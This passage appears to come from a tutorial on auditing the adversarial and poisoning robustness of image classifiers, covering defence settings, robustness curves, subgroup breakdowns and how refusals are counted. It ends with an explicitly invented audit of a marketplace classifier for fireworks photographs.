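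A defence's results depend heavily on its settings. Most developers had found theirs by experiment and gave no rule for choosing settings for new data. Abad and colleagues therefore used the defaults in each defence's published code, which they acknowledge probably understates what some defences can do. With default settings, Metasift was the only defence that worked on ImageNet-1K, keeping accuracy at about 71% and the trigger's success rate below 1%, but the same settings ruined the model on CIFAR-100.

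Chance also affects the results. When the reviewers repeated one experiment ten times, the trigger's success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences. A tester who trains only once at each poisoning rate may mistake a lucky run for a working defence.

### Beyond the stated limits

A curve of robust accuracy against radius is more informative than a single figure, since a real attacker may exceed the radius used in the test. Two models that both score 60% at 8/255 could score 50% and 5% at 12/255. The tester should also include other kinds of attack, such as rotations or colour changes, because the best model in the earlier comparison lost half its robust accuracy against attacks it was not trained on.

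Even within the radius, some inputs can be much easier to attack than the average. To find them, Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, choose training images that seem to lie near a boundary between classes, replace each label with the most likely wrong one, and train the defended model. They then search for a small change to each image that makes the model return to the true label. When 1% of CIFAR-10 was relabelled this way, changes of up to 8/255 restored the true label for 91.10% of the relabelled images whose wrong label the model had learned, while an ordinary attack succeeded on 36.82% of correctly classified images.

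The 91.10% is not a failure rate for ordinary inputs. The planted images were already near a boundary, and similar images with correct labels move the model back towards the right answer. But the figure shows how much weaker a defence can be at its weakest points than its average implies.

Breaking results down by subgroup can reveal weak points without retraining the model. Croce and colleagues found that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 varied greatly between classes and was especially low for deer under max-norm attacks. The differences were generally smaller in more robust models, though some training methods widened them. Results for small groups are less certain. If a model classifies 60 of 100 images correctly, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way.

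When a model can refuse inputs, its score depends heavily on how refusals are counted. Suppose a model faces 1,000 attacked inputs, answers 300 correctly and 100 wrongly, and refuses 600. It is right on 75% of the inputs it answers, right on 30% of all inputs, and avoids an error on 90%. A report should give all three counts and the refusals on clean data. Carlini and colleagues also recommend plotting how clean accuracy falls as the rule for refusing becomes stricter.

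### An invented audit

The following case is invented, including every number. An online marketplace bans fireworks and uses an image classifier to check sellers' photographs. The classifier can accept a photograph, block it or refer it to a human reviewer. The developer trained it on images with added blur, noise and changes of brightness, and it handles poor-quality photographs well. The marketplace wants to know whether the classifier will also stop dishonest sellers.

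The auditors assume that a dishonest seller knows the whole model and can change each pixel value by up to 4/255. Real sellers can edit a photograph in any way that leaves the fireworks recognisable, so passing this test would be necessary but not sufficient. Sellers' photographs also enter the training data once reviewers have labelled them. The marketplace uses at most 20 from each account in a training set of 200,000, so α is 0.5% for a seller with 50 accounts.

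The auditors write down their requirements before testing. They use 2,000 photographs of fireworks and 8,000 of permitted goods, and count fireworks as stopped if the model blocks or refers them.

| Test | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks stopped, clean photographs | At least 95% | 97.5% |
| Fireworks stopped, new phone cameras | At least 90% | 96.0% |
| Fireworks stopped, dim light | At least 90% | 94.0% |
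| Fireworks stopped, heavy compression | At least 90% | 93.0% |
| Permitted goods blocked or referred | At most 5% | 3.9% |
| Fireworks stopped, attack within 4/255 | At least 70% | 4.0% |
| Fireworks accepted with the trigger, 0.5% poison | At most 5% | 74% |

The first attack result was different. Under a standard 20-step PGD attack, the model still stopped 96.5% of the fireworks, and an audit that ended there would have passed it. But the figure was still 95% at a radius of 64/255, and a gradient-free attack cut it to 41% at 4/255, which are both signs of a false result.

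The auditors found that the model rounds every pixel value to one of 64 levels before classifying the image, which leaves PGD without a gradient to follow. They therefore calculated gradients as if there were no rounding, but tested each altered photograph on the complete model. The model still stopped 6% of the firework photographs under this attack. It stopped only 4%, or 80 of the 2,000, when a photograph counted as stopped only if every attack failed on it.

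The auditors found the same pattern with rotations, without using gradients. After one random rotation of up to 20 degrees, the model stopped 95% of the fireworks. When the auditors tried 50 rotations of each photograph and kept the one that most helped the seller, the model stopped only 61%.

For the poisoning test, the auditors added photographs of permitted goods with a small logo in the corner to the training data. Reviewers would label these correctly, but the model could learn that the logo means "permitted". The auditors trained five models at each poisoning rate and averaged the results.

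| Poisoned share | Clean photographs handled correctly | Fireworks with the logo accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.4% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 96.4% | 22% |
| 0.5% | 96.3% | 74% |
| 1% | 96.1% | 90% |

Nobody would have noticed this from the accuracy column. The breakdown by subgroup showed a further problem. The model referred 9% of permitted goods photographed with older phones to reviewers, compared with 2.4% of permitted goods overall, so honest sellers with cheap equipment would wait longer.

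The auditors conclude that the classifier can sort photographs from honest sellers but cannot be relied on to stop dishonest ones. They advise the developer to remove the rounding step, which hid the weakness without reducing it, and to try adversarial training. Cutting the limit from 20 photographs per account to four would lower α to 0.1%, but at that rate the model still accepts 22% of fireworks with the logo, so the marketplace also needs a way to detect linked accounts. The retrained model must repeat all six steps, including the natural-shift tests that the current model passed, because adversarial training could make it worse at those.
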